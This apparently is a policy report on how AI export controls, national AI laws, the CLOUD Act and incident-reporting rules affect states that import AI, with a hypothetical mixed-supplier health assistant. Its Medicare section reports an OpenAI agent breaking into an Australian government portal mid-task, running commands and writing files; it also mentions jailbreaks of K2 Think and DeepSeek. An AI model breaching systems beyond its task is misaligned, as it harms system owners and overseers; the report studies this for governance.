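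The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

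The flaw probably did not justify this. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. If they were right, the order took a heavily filtered American model away from foreign hospitals and left them a Chinese one that could do the same thing.

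Some observers suspected that the Trump administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted. That history doesn't prove a motive, but a foreign government judging whether the danger was real had to consider it.

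On 26 June Lutnick partly restored access. Organisations named in an annex to a second letter could use Mythos, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable remained restricted. An Indonesian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos, but an engineer at a power company in Jakarta could not.

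Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised to look for security risks, report them to the US government and work with it on releasing future models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to bring the licences back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos for its foreign partners when Fable returned.

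Washington thus made a decision about risk for users everywhere, and public accounts do not describe any importing state taking part. Even close allies had little influence. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that hospitals in Britain had been piloting it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at that month's G7 summit to renegotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI, but most hedging states are not G7 members.

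The order meets two of the three conditions for a practice that has travelled. It applied to the foreign deployments, and Anthropic had to carry it out. It fails the third because people abroad could not check the reasoning. Commerce published no criteria, and the letter was secret until Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The filter that came out of the talks did reach Jakarta. Fable's users there got whatever protection it offers, along with its false alarms, but had no say in how strict it should be.

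The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had long advised that using software over a network is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument that giving foreigners access "releases" the technology to them. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs.

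Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the order more plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information, for example about cyberattack tools. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. An American customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

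Washington may not need many more such orders. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its developers' future models too. Neither government can do much about weights that people have already downloaded. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models, which reportedly do most of what Fable does, as an alternative supply that American controls cannot reach. A ministry that has downloaded one of them can keep running it, but no government can recall the model if a tester finds a serious flaw.

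### The importing state's own law

In December 2025, Vietnam became the first Southeast Asian country to pass a comprehensive AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but exempts systems used solely for defence, security or intelligence. Providers must classify their systems by risk. High-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, need a conformity assessment before use.

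A foreign company that provides a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system also needs mandatory certification, the company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. This gives officials someone to question and perhaps to fine. Health, education and finance systems that were already running have until September 2027 to comply, so some of the systems that most need checking will be among the last required to comply.

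The law distinguishes the developer of a model from the provider that puts a system into use under its own name. If a Vietnamese health ministry downloaded Qwen and had a local firm adapt it, Alibaba would be the developer, perhaps with no business in the country, and the firm or the ministry would be the provider. It makes sense to place the duty on the provider, which chose the final version, knows what the system is for and is within reach of Vietnamese inspectors. But the provider may also be the party least able to carry out a safety evaluation, for lack of engineers that the law can't supply.

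Kazakhstan's AI law came into force in January 2026. It bans some uses, including manipulation that people cannot detect and the scoring of citizens by their behaviour, and requires labels on synthetic content. These provisions govern what people do with AI inside Kazakhstan, so they apply to American and Chinese models alike, but they are much easier to enforce against a local operator than against a developer with no office there.

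Indonesia has relied mostly on older internet rules. Its 2023 circular on AI ethics is only guidance, but a 2020 ministerial regulation requires foreign online services to register and keep prohibited content off their systems. The communications ministry can block services that do not comply, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam for failing to register. In November 2025 it warned 25 more services, including ChatGPT, that they could also be blocked.

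Registration gives Indonesian officials a company to contact, but it does not require the company to test its model. When a ministry runs downloaded weights in Jakarta, officials have no foreign service to block.

Malaysia aimed to have an AI governance bill ready by mid-2026. When a foreign chatbot caused a scandal that January, the Malaysian regulator had to use general communications law.

### Blocking Grok

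The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the new year, users found that it would edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which it often posted publicly.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January. It found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia the next day.

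On 9 January X had limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make the images. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user on X. It said it would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the regulator said it had confirmed that new safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X made written commitments, and warned that it would block Grok again if X broke them.

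The blocks probably helped, but other governments were pressing xAI at the same time. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, the day of the main change. Reuters reporters who tested Grok with the new safeguards in place still got sexualised images in many cases, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not consented.

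However, two hedging states got xAI, a foreign developer, to respond within weeks by blocking Grok under laws that predate modern chatbots. This worked because xAI hosted Grok and wanted users in those states. People can get around such blocks with a VPN, but the company still loses customers and is embarrassed. Blocking suits harms that anyone can see. If a health assistant gave out wrong doses, a regulator would not notice from public posts, and it would find it harder to block a service run by its own health ministry.

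### Foreign law inside a local data centre

Governments often respond to foreign legal power by insisting that their data stay in the country. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 limits the protection this gives. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a communications or cloud company within American jurisdiction must comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

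If the health ministry's assistant ran on Amazon's cloud in Jakarta, an American court could therefore order Amazon to hand over any patient conversations it could access, even if the model were Chinese. Running the same model on the ministry's own Nvidia chips would avoid the problem, because selling a chip doesn't give Nvidia control of the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

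The act is less sweeping than some politicians suggest. Investigators need a warrant to obtain the content of messages, and a provider can contest an order. But a provider can use the act's special procedure for objecting that disclosure would break foreign law only if the foreign state has an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while Indonesia and Malaysia do not. Indonesian and Malaysian police usually have to request evidence held by American companies through slower diplomatic channels. After an attack on an Indonesian hospital, American investigators might see the cloud company's records before Indonesian police do.

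China has comparable powers. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so buying cloud services from Huawei may replace one foreign government's access with another's. Neither country's law requires the cloud company to check how safely a model behaves.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a more unusual arrangement. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign law would govern data held on Saudi soil. People call such places "data embassies", after the one that Estonia set up in Luxembourg to keep copies of its government records. The draft describes three versions:

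- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, under its own law and with certain diplomatic protections.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the centre under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law would apply.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help to carry out that state's court orders.

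The draft is mainly about who may demand the data. Choosing American law for a hub would add little model testing, since SB 53 applies to developers regardless of where a data centre is. Choosing European law would not automatically make a Saudi data centre part of the EU market. A hub might do more for an importing state with its own AI law. If Vietnam placed a health service in a private hub, it could try to apply its conformity rules there and negotiate a right of entry for its inspectors.

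But the other laws would still apply. American chips would be subject to export conditions, and an American company running the hub would have to obey the CLOUD Act. Vietnamese officials would need Saudi cooperation to enforce their rules several thousand kilometres away.

### Do rules spread with trade?

Two well-known theories try to explain how one power's rules take hold in other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the first in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the EU can regulate world markets without persuading anyone if five conditions hold. The EU must have a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and strict standards. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Firms then follow the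 EU's rules worldwide, and may lobby their own governments to adopt similar ones.

AI meets the fifth condition only in part. Developers usually test a set of weights once and publish one set of results, so European and Californian duties to evaluate a model can benefit people in Jakarta. Filters and features are easier to vary by country. X promised to block some of Grok's images only where they are illegal. Meta excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, citing regulatory uncertainty. Indonesians could use those models, but without any European protection.

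The Fable shutdown is an American counterpart of Bradford's effect. Commerce restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not tell the two groups apart in time. With more notice, a developer could check nationality or sort customers by country, so this may not happen again. Future orders could then affect only people abroad, who have no vote in the United States.

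Bradford's theory explains legislation better. Vietnam's risk categories and conformity assessments resemble the EU AI Act's, and so do several of Kazakhstan's bans. But countries can copy a law much faster than they can build an institution like the Commission's AI Office. They also lack the EU's market power, so a developer that ignored Vietnam's rules would lose far fewer customers than one that ignored Europe's.

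Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz proposed the second theory in *The Beijing Effect* (2021), a study of China's influence on how other countries govern data. They found that this influence travels more through the cables, data centres and equipment that Chinese companies build than through Chinese laws that apply abroad. Importing governments also encourage it, because many want "data sovereignty" and see China as a supplier and a model. Erie and Streinz warn that these governments may come to depend on the Chinese companies that built their systems.

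Malaysia fits this account fairly well. Its government considered Huawei's chips for a project meant to keep data out of American reach. Egypt fits it less well, since its sovereign data centre is to run on Nvidia's technology. The demand for sovereignty can help whichever supplier makes the better offer.

Open-weight models add a route for foreign law's influence that Erie and Streinz did not study. China's Interim Measures do not apply in Indonesia, but the models that Indonesians download have been trained to refuse some political questions, which helps their developers comply with the measures in China. Chinese content rules can therefore affect an Indonesian user more than the safety testing that the same measures require, because the tests cover a filtered service in China. This influence is easier to remove than an American court's power over a cloud company, because a company can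 retrain a model to drop such refusals, as Perplexity did with R1, but an importing state cannot change the CLOUD Act.

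## Incident reporting: who is told when something goes wrong

Several laws that require developers to test their models also require them to report accidents. Such a report could be more useful to a foreign ministry than a test result, because it describes something that went wrong in use, perhaps in a system like the ministry's own. But somebody first has to notice the incident and have a reason to tell the country where it happened.

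### Who can see an incident

Suppose the health ministry's AI assistant fails twice in one week. It tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, and someone uses it to break into a hospital's network.

The patient's doctor might discover the first failure, but only if the patient mentions the assistant. Otherwise the hospital treats the patient and records only an overdose. The ministry could find the assistant's answer in its logs if it kept them and had a reason to search. With a hosted model, the supplier might also hold a copy of the conversation, but its filters would probably miss the error.

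A developer is much better placed to see the attack on the hospital if it hosts the model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used Claude for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies, government databases and other critical systems. If the group had used a downloaded model, the victims might have noticed an intruder without learning that a model had helped.

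The *International AI Safety Report* lists hardware, prompts, the model's internal computations and its outputs as things that people can monitor. When the ministry runs the weights itself, it can monitor all four, but the developer can't monitor any. Some developers put hidden marks in a model's output, which could help an investigator trace a text's origin, but people can remove or forge these marks.

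A cloud company usually sees less of what a model does than a developer that hosts its own model. It may notice that a customer's machines are being used to attack someone, or hear from the victim, but it has little chance of noticing that a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug.

### What the reporting laws require

The table compares the reporting rules in four places that supply or regulate exported models and in two importing states. California, New York and the EU require the model's developer to report incidents. China and Malaysia require whoever runs the affected network to do so, and Vietnam divides the duty among developers, providers and users.

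| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority with jurisdiction | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
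| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours from learning of the incident | A new state office in the financial regulator | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
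| China, cybersecurity incident measures (in force since November 2025) | Harm to networks, systems or data above set thresholds, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Chinese cyberspace, police or sector authorities | No routine publication |
| Vietnam, AI law | An AI system causes or threatens significant damage to life, health, rights, property or important systems | Promptly, with details left to government rules | Vietnamese authorities | Left to government rules |
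| Malaysia, Cyber Security Act 2024 | A cyber incident at a designated critical operator, which can include health care | At once, with details in 6 hours and more in 14 days | National Cyber Security Agency and the sector's lead body | No duty to inform the public |

The first four laws do not require anyone to inform the government of an importing state. California's officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments. The national authorities in the EU law are those of EU member states.

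California's 24-hour rule might be an exception. When an incident puts someone in imminent danger, the developer must tell an authority "with jurisdiction" suited to the nature of the incident. If the person in danger is in Jakarta, that could arguably mean the Indonesian police. But the rule also refers to what other law requires, and no court has interpreted it. California must also accept reports from the public, so an Indonesian doctor could file one, though the state does not have to review it.

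What counts as an incident matters as much as who must be told. If the patient who took the wrong dose died, the incident would probably not count under SB 53, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. It would not count under the Chinese or Malaysian rules either, which concern damage to computer systems. Vietnam's law would cover it, and so would the EU's definition of a serious incident, which does not explicitly require the victim to be in Europe. A cautious developer might therefore report a death in Jakarta to the EU but not to the Indonesian government.

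The EU's precise deadlines come from a code of practice, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes as voluntary guidance for complying with the act. A developer that signs has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also promise to keep collecting user feedback and information about breaches after release, which makes them more likely to learn of an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, but no major Chinese developer was.

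China has the shortest deadlines in the table, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report an incident and most other network operators four. But its rules apply only to operators that build or run networks in mainland China or provide services over them. If Huawei's cloud in Cairo leaked Egyptian patients' records, the Chinese rules would not require Huawei to tell Egypt. If the same fault also affected systems in China, the Chinese authorities might hear of it within hours.

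Under most of these laws, the reporting deadline runs from when somebody discovers the incident, so a short deadline doesn't help if nobody is looking for incidents. The failure to look was a large part of the problem in the best-documented case of a developer notifying a foreign government.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia is an American ally and does not hedge in the sense used here, but its case is still useful. An American developer's AI broke into a public system there, the developer had to tell the government, and documents later tabled in parliament show nearly every step. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline.

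On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back.

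OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or stolen passwords. The model was for internal use. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The portal was one of several targets. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI later named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

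Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare incident, and OpenAI did not notice it until August, when it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI had begun that review because other models it had built broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident internally by 12 August.

OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed five paragraphs to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the next afternoon. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Although the email had offered a briefing, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September,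 according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations the next day.

The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about the first 55 days, but knew about it for the remaining 29, while the flaw was presumably still there for anyone else to find.

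OpenAI says it waited those 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. A short warning that a server was open to strangers did not need a complete investigation, though an early notice may be wrong and can send officials looking for the wrong thing. What OpenAI eventually sent was fairly short anyway. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

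OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the company's response, and describes the incident as part of "an emerging global challenge". The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October and conceded that the company had botched its handling of the incident.

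The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government. Australia had designed its procedures for malicious hackers, and officials were unsure whether an AI agent that broke in while researching health spending was anything new. They therefore did not consider early on what the break-in meant beyond the one server.

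None of the laws in the table would clearly have forced OpenAI to write sooner. Nobody was hurt, so the breach probably fell outside SB 53. New York's act was not yet in force, and the EU's duties mainly concern models on the European market, while this model was internal. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would have run from the discovery in August. A report would have been due to California's government around 27 August. Australia required certain businesses to report ransomware payments, but apparently had no rule requiring a foreign developer to report an intrusion by its agent.

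Press accounts differ on how far Australia has closed that gap. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests in its headline that mandatory reporting is coming. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and sets no start date. Both are right, because ministers went further than the review. On 10 November they announced a planned regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027, and the government has not yet said how many hours companies would have to report.

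Ministers also accepted a recommendation to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company could commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The Medicare notice was late mainly because logs had not been searched, and the new crime might do more than a deadline to make developers search their old logs. It could also discourage reporting, because a company that finds a crime in its logs has a reason to keep quiet unless the law gives it some credit for coming forward.

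### Would a hedging state have fared better?

Most hedging states would probably have fared worse than Australia. It has a round-the-clock cyber operations centre, an AI safety institute and a signals intelligence agency, yet the news still took nine days to reach the government's senior leaders. Australia also had influence over OpenAI, because AI companies see its land and renewable energy as good for data centres and its prime minister could embarrass the company in front of world leaders. Egypt would have found it harder to bring OpenAI's strategy chief before its parliament within a month.

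Malaysia and Indonesia got quick changes from xAI by blocking Grok, but that would not have worked here. The agent was an internal model with no customers in the country, so there was nothing to block except OpenAI's unrelated products.

Hedging might also slow warnings, though no public case shows this happening. An American company that knows of an unfixed flaw in a foreign government's server may hesitate to describe it to that government if its networks run on Huawei equipment, or may ask the US government first.

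With a Chinese developer, the obstacle is clearer because it is in Chinese law. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to China's industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a DeepSeek agent broke into a Malaysian ministry through a flaw in American server software, DeepSeek could warn the software's maker, but it might break Chinese law by explaining the flaw to the Malaysian ministry.

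Chinese regulators have shown that they care who is told first about a security flaw. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many servers use, and told the foundation that maintains it. The next month the industry ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

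A hedging state could do better than Australia did in one respect. Australia was a bystander whose server happened to be in the agent's way. A ministry that buys AI can write its contract to include a deadline for reporting incidents, a named official to call and a duty to report before the investigation is over. Those terms would help with the supplier's own service, but not with agents belonging to companies the ministry has never dealt with.

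Singapore may be an exception, because it has a capable testing institute that already works with its British and American counterparts. PM&C mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. How quickly the companies told the governments concerned would be better evidence than any argument from the Australian case.

### How incidents in hedging states come to light

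There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese model giving harmful advice through a government service in Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil or the Gulf. The known incidents involving Chinese models and clouds in such countries mostly concern data, outages or weak safeguards. They came to light in four ways.

In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. Wiz then published its findings, so users in hedging states who had entered private information could learn of the exposure from the news.

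The security firm Adversa AI got past the safeguards of K2 Think, the Emirati model built on Alibaba's Qwen, within hours of its release in September 2025. The service displayed the model's reasoning, including which rule had led it to refuse a request, so an attacker could write the next request to avoid that rule. The weakness was in how the operator presented the model, so Alibaba would have had little to report.

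After South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, its privacy commission found that the company had been sending the text of users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without the users' consent. South Korean officials learned this through inquiries under their own privacy law and published it in April.

Outages get reported because they are nearly impossible to conceal. When lithium batteries caught fire in a Singapore data centre in September 2024, some of Alibaba Cloud's services in the region stopped working. Alibaba posted updates for its customers, who already knew something was wrong.

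**The supplier's monitoring caught the incident,** as with the attacks on Vietnam. Of the four, only this one depends on the developer seeing how people use its model, and the example involves a hosted American service.

These cases came to light through a handful of researchers, one determined regulator, a fire and one company's threat team. None of these would have revealed an inconspicuous error that a health assistant kept repeating.

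Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 dangerous answers in a year, and patients or doctors notice 100 of them. If the ministry's staff trace 50 of those to the assistant and the ministry publishes a tenth of the traced cases, the public record will contain five incidents. A second ministry with an equally bad assistant but no logs would publish none.

A low incident count may reflect good safety or poor detection, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. The Medicare breach, for example, appeared in no statistics until August 2026, because the affected agency hadn't noticed it and the company that caused it hadn't looked.

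Incident counts are also biased against suppliers that monitor and disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their hosted models, publish reports on misuse and attract heavy press coverage. A downloaded Chinese model has no equivalent source of incident reports. A procurement official comparing public incident records might therefore conclude that Qwen was safer, when the difference mainly reflects which models were being monitored. Penalising the supplier with the longer record would also discourage other suppliers from disclosing incidents.

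### Databases and voluntary promises

An importing state with no legal right to incident reports can still read those that others have collected. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, run by a small American non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Volunteer editors check the submissions and group news stories about the same event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, which was a record but very small compared with the number of people who use AI.

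The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has a monitor that uses software to scan the news every day for stories about AI causing harm or nearly doing so. The software sorts these stories by type, severity and country. It finds more events than volunteers can, but makes more mistakes in classifying them.

The OECD's monitor and the incident database both depend on journalists. The OECD built its monitor on English-language news, and most of the database's sources are in English. Malaysia and Singapore have a large English-language press, so a scandal there has a fair chance of being recorded. An overdose covered only by an Arabic newspaper in Upper Egypt or a Portuguese one in northern Brazil could easily be missing. Comparing countries with these databases is therefore risky, since a difference between Malaysia and Egypt may reflect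 how much of their news is in English rather than how many incidents occurred.

The press also favours incidents that make a good story, as Grok's images did. A model that starts refusing patients' questions in Javanese too often after being badly compressed is unlikely to make the news.

In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework to make incident reports comparable. It lists 29 pieces of information, including what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. Seven of these are mandatory for a complete report. A government could adopt the list for its own reports without joining anything. Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore already subscribe to the OECD's principles on AI, so the framework should be politically acceptable in several hedging states. For downloaded models, governments would do well to add the exact version and any local changes,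 because another ministry needs both to tell whether its own copy has the same fault.

The framework does not oblige anyone to report, and a good form doesn't help with incidents that nobody noticed. It would be most useful after a country had passed a reporting law or written a reporting duty into its contracts. Officials could then compare a wrong dose recommended in Malay with one recommended in Indonesian and see whether the same model produced both.

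The newest promise to share alerts about serious incidents is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

OpenAI's signature has some value after the Medicare affair, because the company has now publicly promised to do what it failed to do in August. But a government can use only publicity to hold it to that promise. The missing signatures matter more to hedging states than to most others. Indonesia's early Sahabat-AI, for example, was built on models from Meta and Google. The Chinese government has promised nothing under the Call and still prohibits sending details of unpublished flaws abroad, so a Chinese developer might need its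 permission to send Jakarta a detailed alert.

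## What falls between suppliers in a mixed stack

Licences, usage policies, test results and reporting laws each cover part of an AI system. Following one system through all of them helps show what they miss. No ministry in a hedging state has published enough detail to do this with a real system, so the health assistant described here is hypothetical, although a ministry could buy or download every part of it.

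Suppose the ministry is in Malaysia and is the system's operator. It downloads Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which a Malaysian firm trains further on Malay medical text and compresses to 4 bits. The adapted copy runs on eight Nvidia chips in a local company's data centre and answers most questions by itself. A small program, the router, picks out the hard ones. For these, the adapted copy translates the question into English, Anthropic's Claude answers over the network, and the adapted copy translates the answer into Malay.

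### Who owes what to whom

The grid shows each party's duties before the ministry negotiates anything extra.

| Component | Safety evaluation | Usage policy | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Alibaba owes the ministry nothing | The ministry owes Alibaba nothing, because the Apache licence bans no use | Alibaba owes the ministry nothing |
| Adapted copy (local firm) | The firm owes the ministry any tests in their contract | Only what the contract contains | The firm owes the ministry notice only if the contract requires it |
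| Nvidia chips (exporter) | Nobody owes one | The exporter answers to the US government for where the chips go and who uses them | Nobody owes one about harm to patients |
| Data centre (local company) | Nobody owes one | The ministry owes the data centre compliance with its terms | The data centre owes Malaysia's cyber agency notice of cyber incidents, if it is a designated critical operator |
| Router (local firm) | Nobody owes one unless the contract mentions it | None | Nobody owes one unless the contract mentions it |
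| Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic owes the public summaries of its risk assessments, under Californian law | The ministry owes Anthropic compliance, and answers for its patients too | Anthropic owes California notice of critical incidents, which would not include a wrong dose |
| Whole assistant (ministry) | The ministry decides for itself | Patients owe the ministry compliance with any rules it sets | The ministry owes the cyber agency notice of cyber incidents, if it is a designated critical operator |

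Only the data centre and the ministry must report incidents to a Malaysian authority, and only cyber incidents. Medical-device law might add duties if it covers software that recommends treatment. The health assistant would then have a regulator, which most government chatbots lack.

Alibaba's row is empty partly because the model is fairly small. Its training probably used just under the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter for each token of training text. With 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. A ministry with eight chips can use models that are small enough to run locally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that such models may fall below the thresholds for the heaviest duties.

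### A wrong dose in Malay

A mother asks how much paracetamol to give a ten-kilogram child who also takes epilepsy medicine. The router classifies the question as hard, so it goes to Claude, which receives it in English and answers 150 milligrams, an ordinary dose for that weight. The adapted copy adds a zero when it translates the answer into Malay, and the mother reads 1,500 milligrams.

Every component may have passed its own tests, but nobody had tested them together. Claude's answer was fine. The firm had checked that its copy could answer medical questions, but not that it could preserve a number when translating.

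Testing each part separately can make the whole system look safer than it is. In a hypothetical example, suppose Claude answers 99 of 100 such questions safely, and the adapted copy preserves the meaning 98 times out of 100 in each direction. If the errors are independent, the share of safe answers is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 95 percent. About five patients in a hundred would get an unsafe answer, compared with the one in a hundred expected from tests of Claude alone.

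An investigator would also struggle to find the cause, because the logs are split. Anthropic may have a record of an English question and a correct answer, while the ministry has the Malay question and the wrong answer. The data centre has a record only of its chips being busy. Someone who saw only the ministry's log might blame Claude, and someone who saw only Anthropic's might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. To make the records matchable, the local firm would have had to set up the system before launch to attach the same reference number to every step of a request.

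Each supplier is responsible only for its own layer. The firm can say that its contract covers the adapted model, Anthropic can show that Claude gave a sound answer, and Alibaba never promised anything. The ministry is responsible for how the layers work together, but it may not employ anyone who understands this.

Anthropic's rule on human review of treatment recommendations might have prevented the harm. A clinician would probably have noticed the extra zero if the review came after the translation into Malay. But no supplier requires a review of the easier questions, which the adapted copy answers alone. So unless the ministry has its own policy, a router setting determines which patients get a human check.

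### A flaw in the base model

Six months after launch, a researcher posts a piece of text that makes Qwen3-32B answer almost any harmful request. Something similar has happened to DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that someone had shared on social media. It also worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

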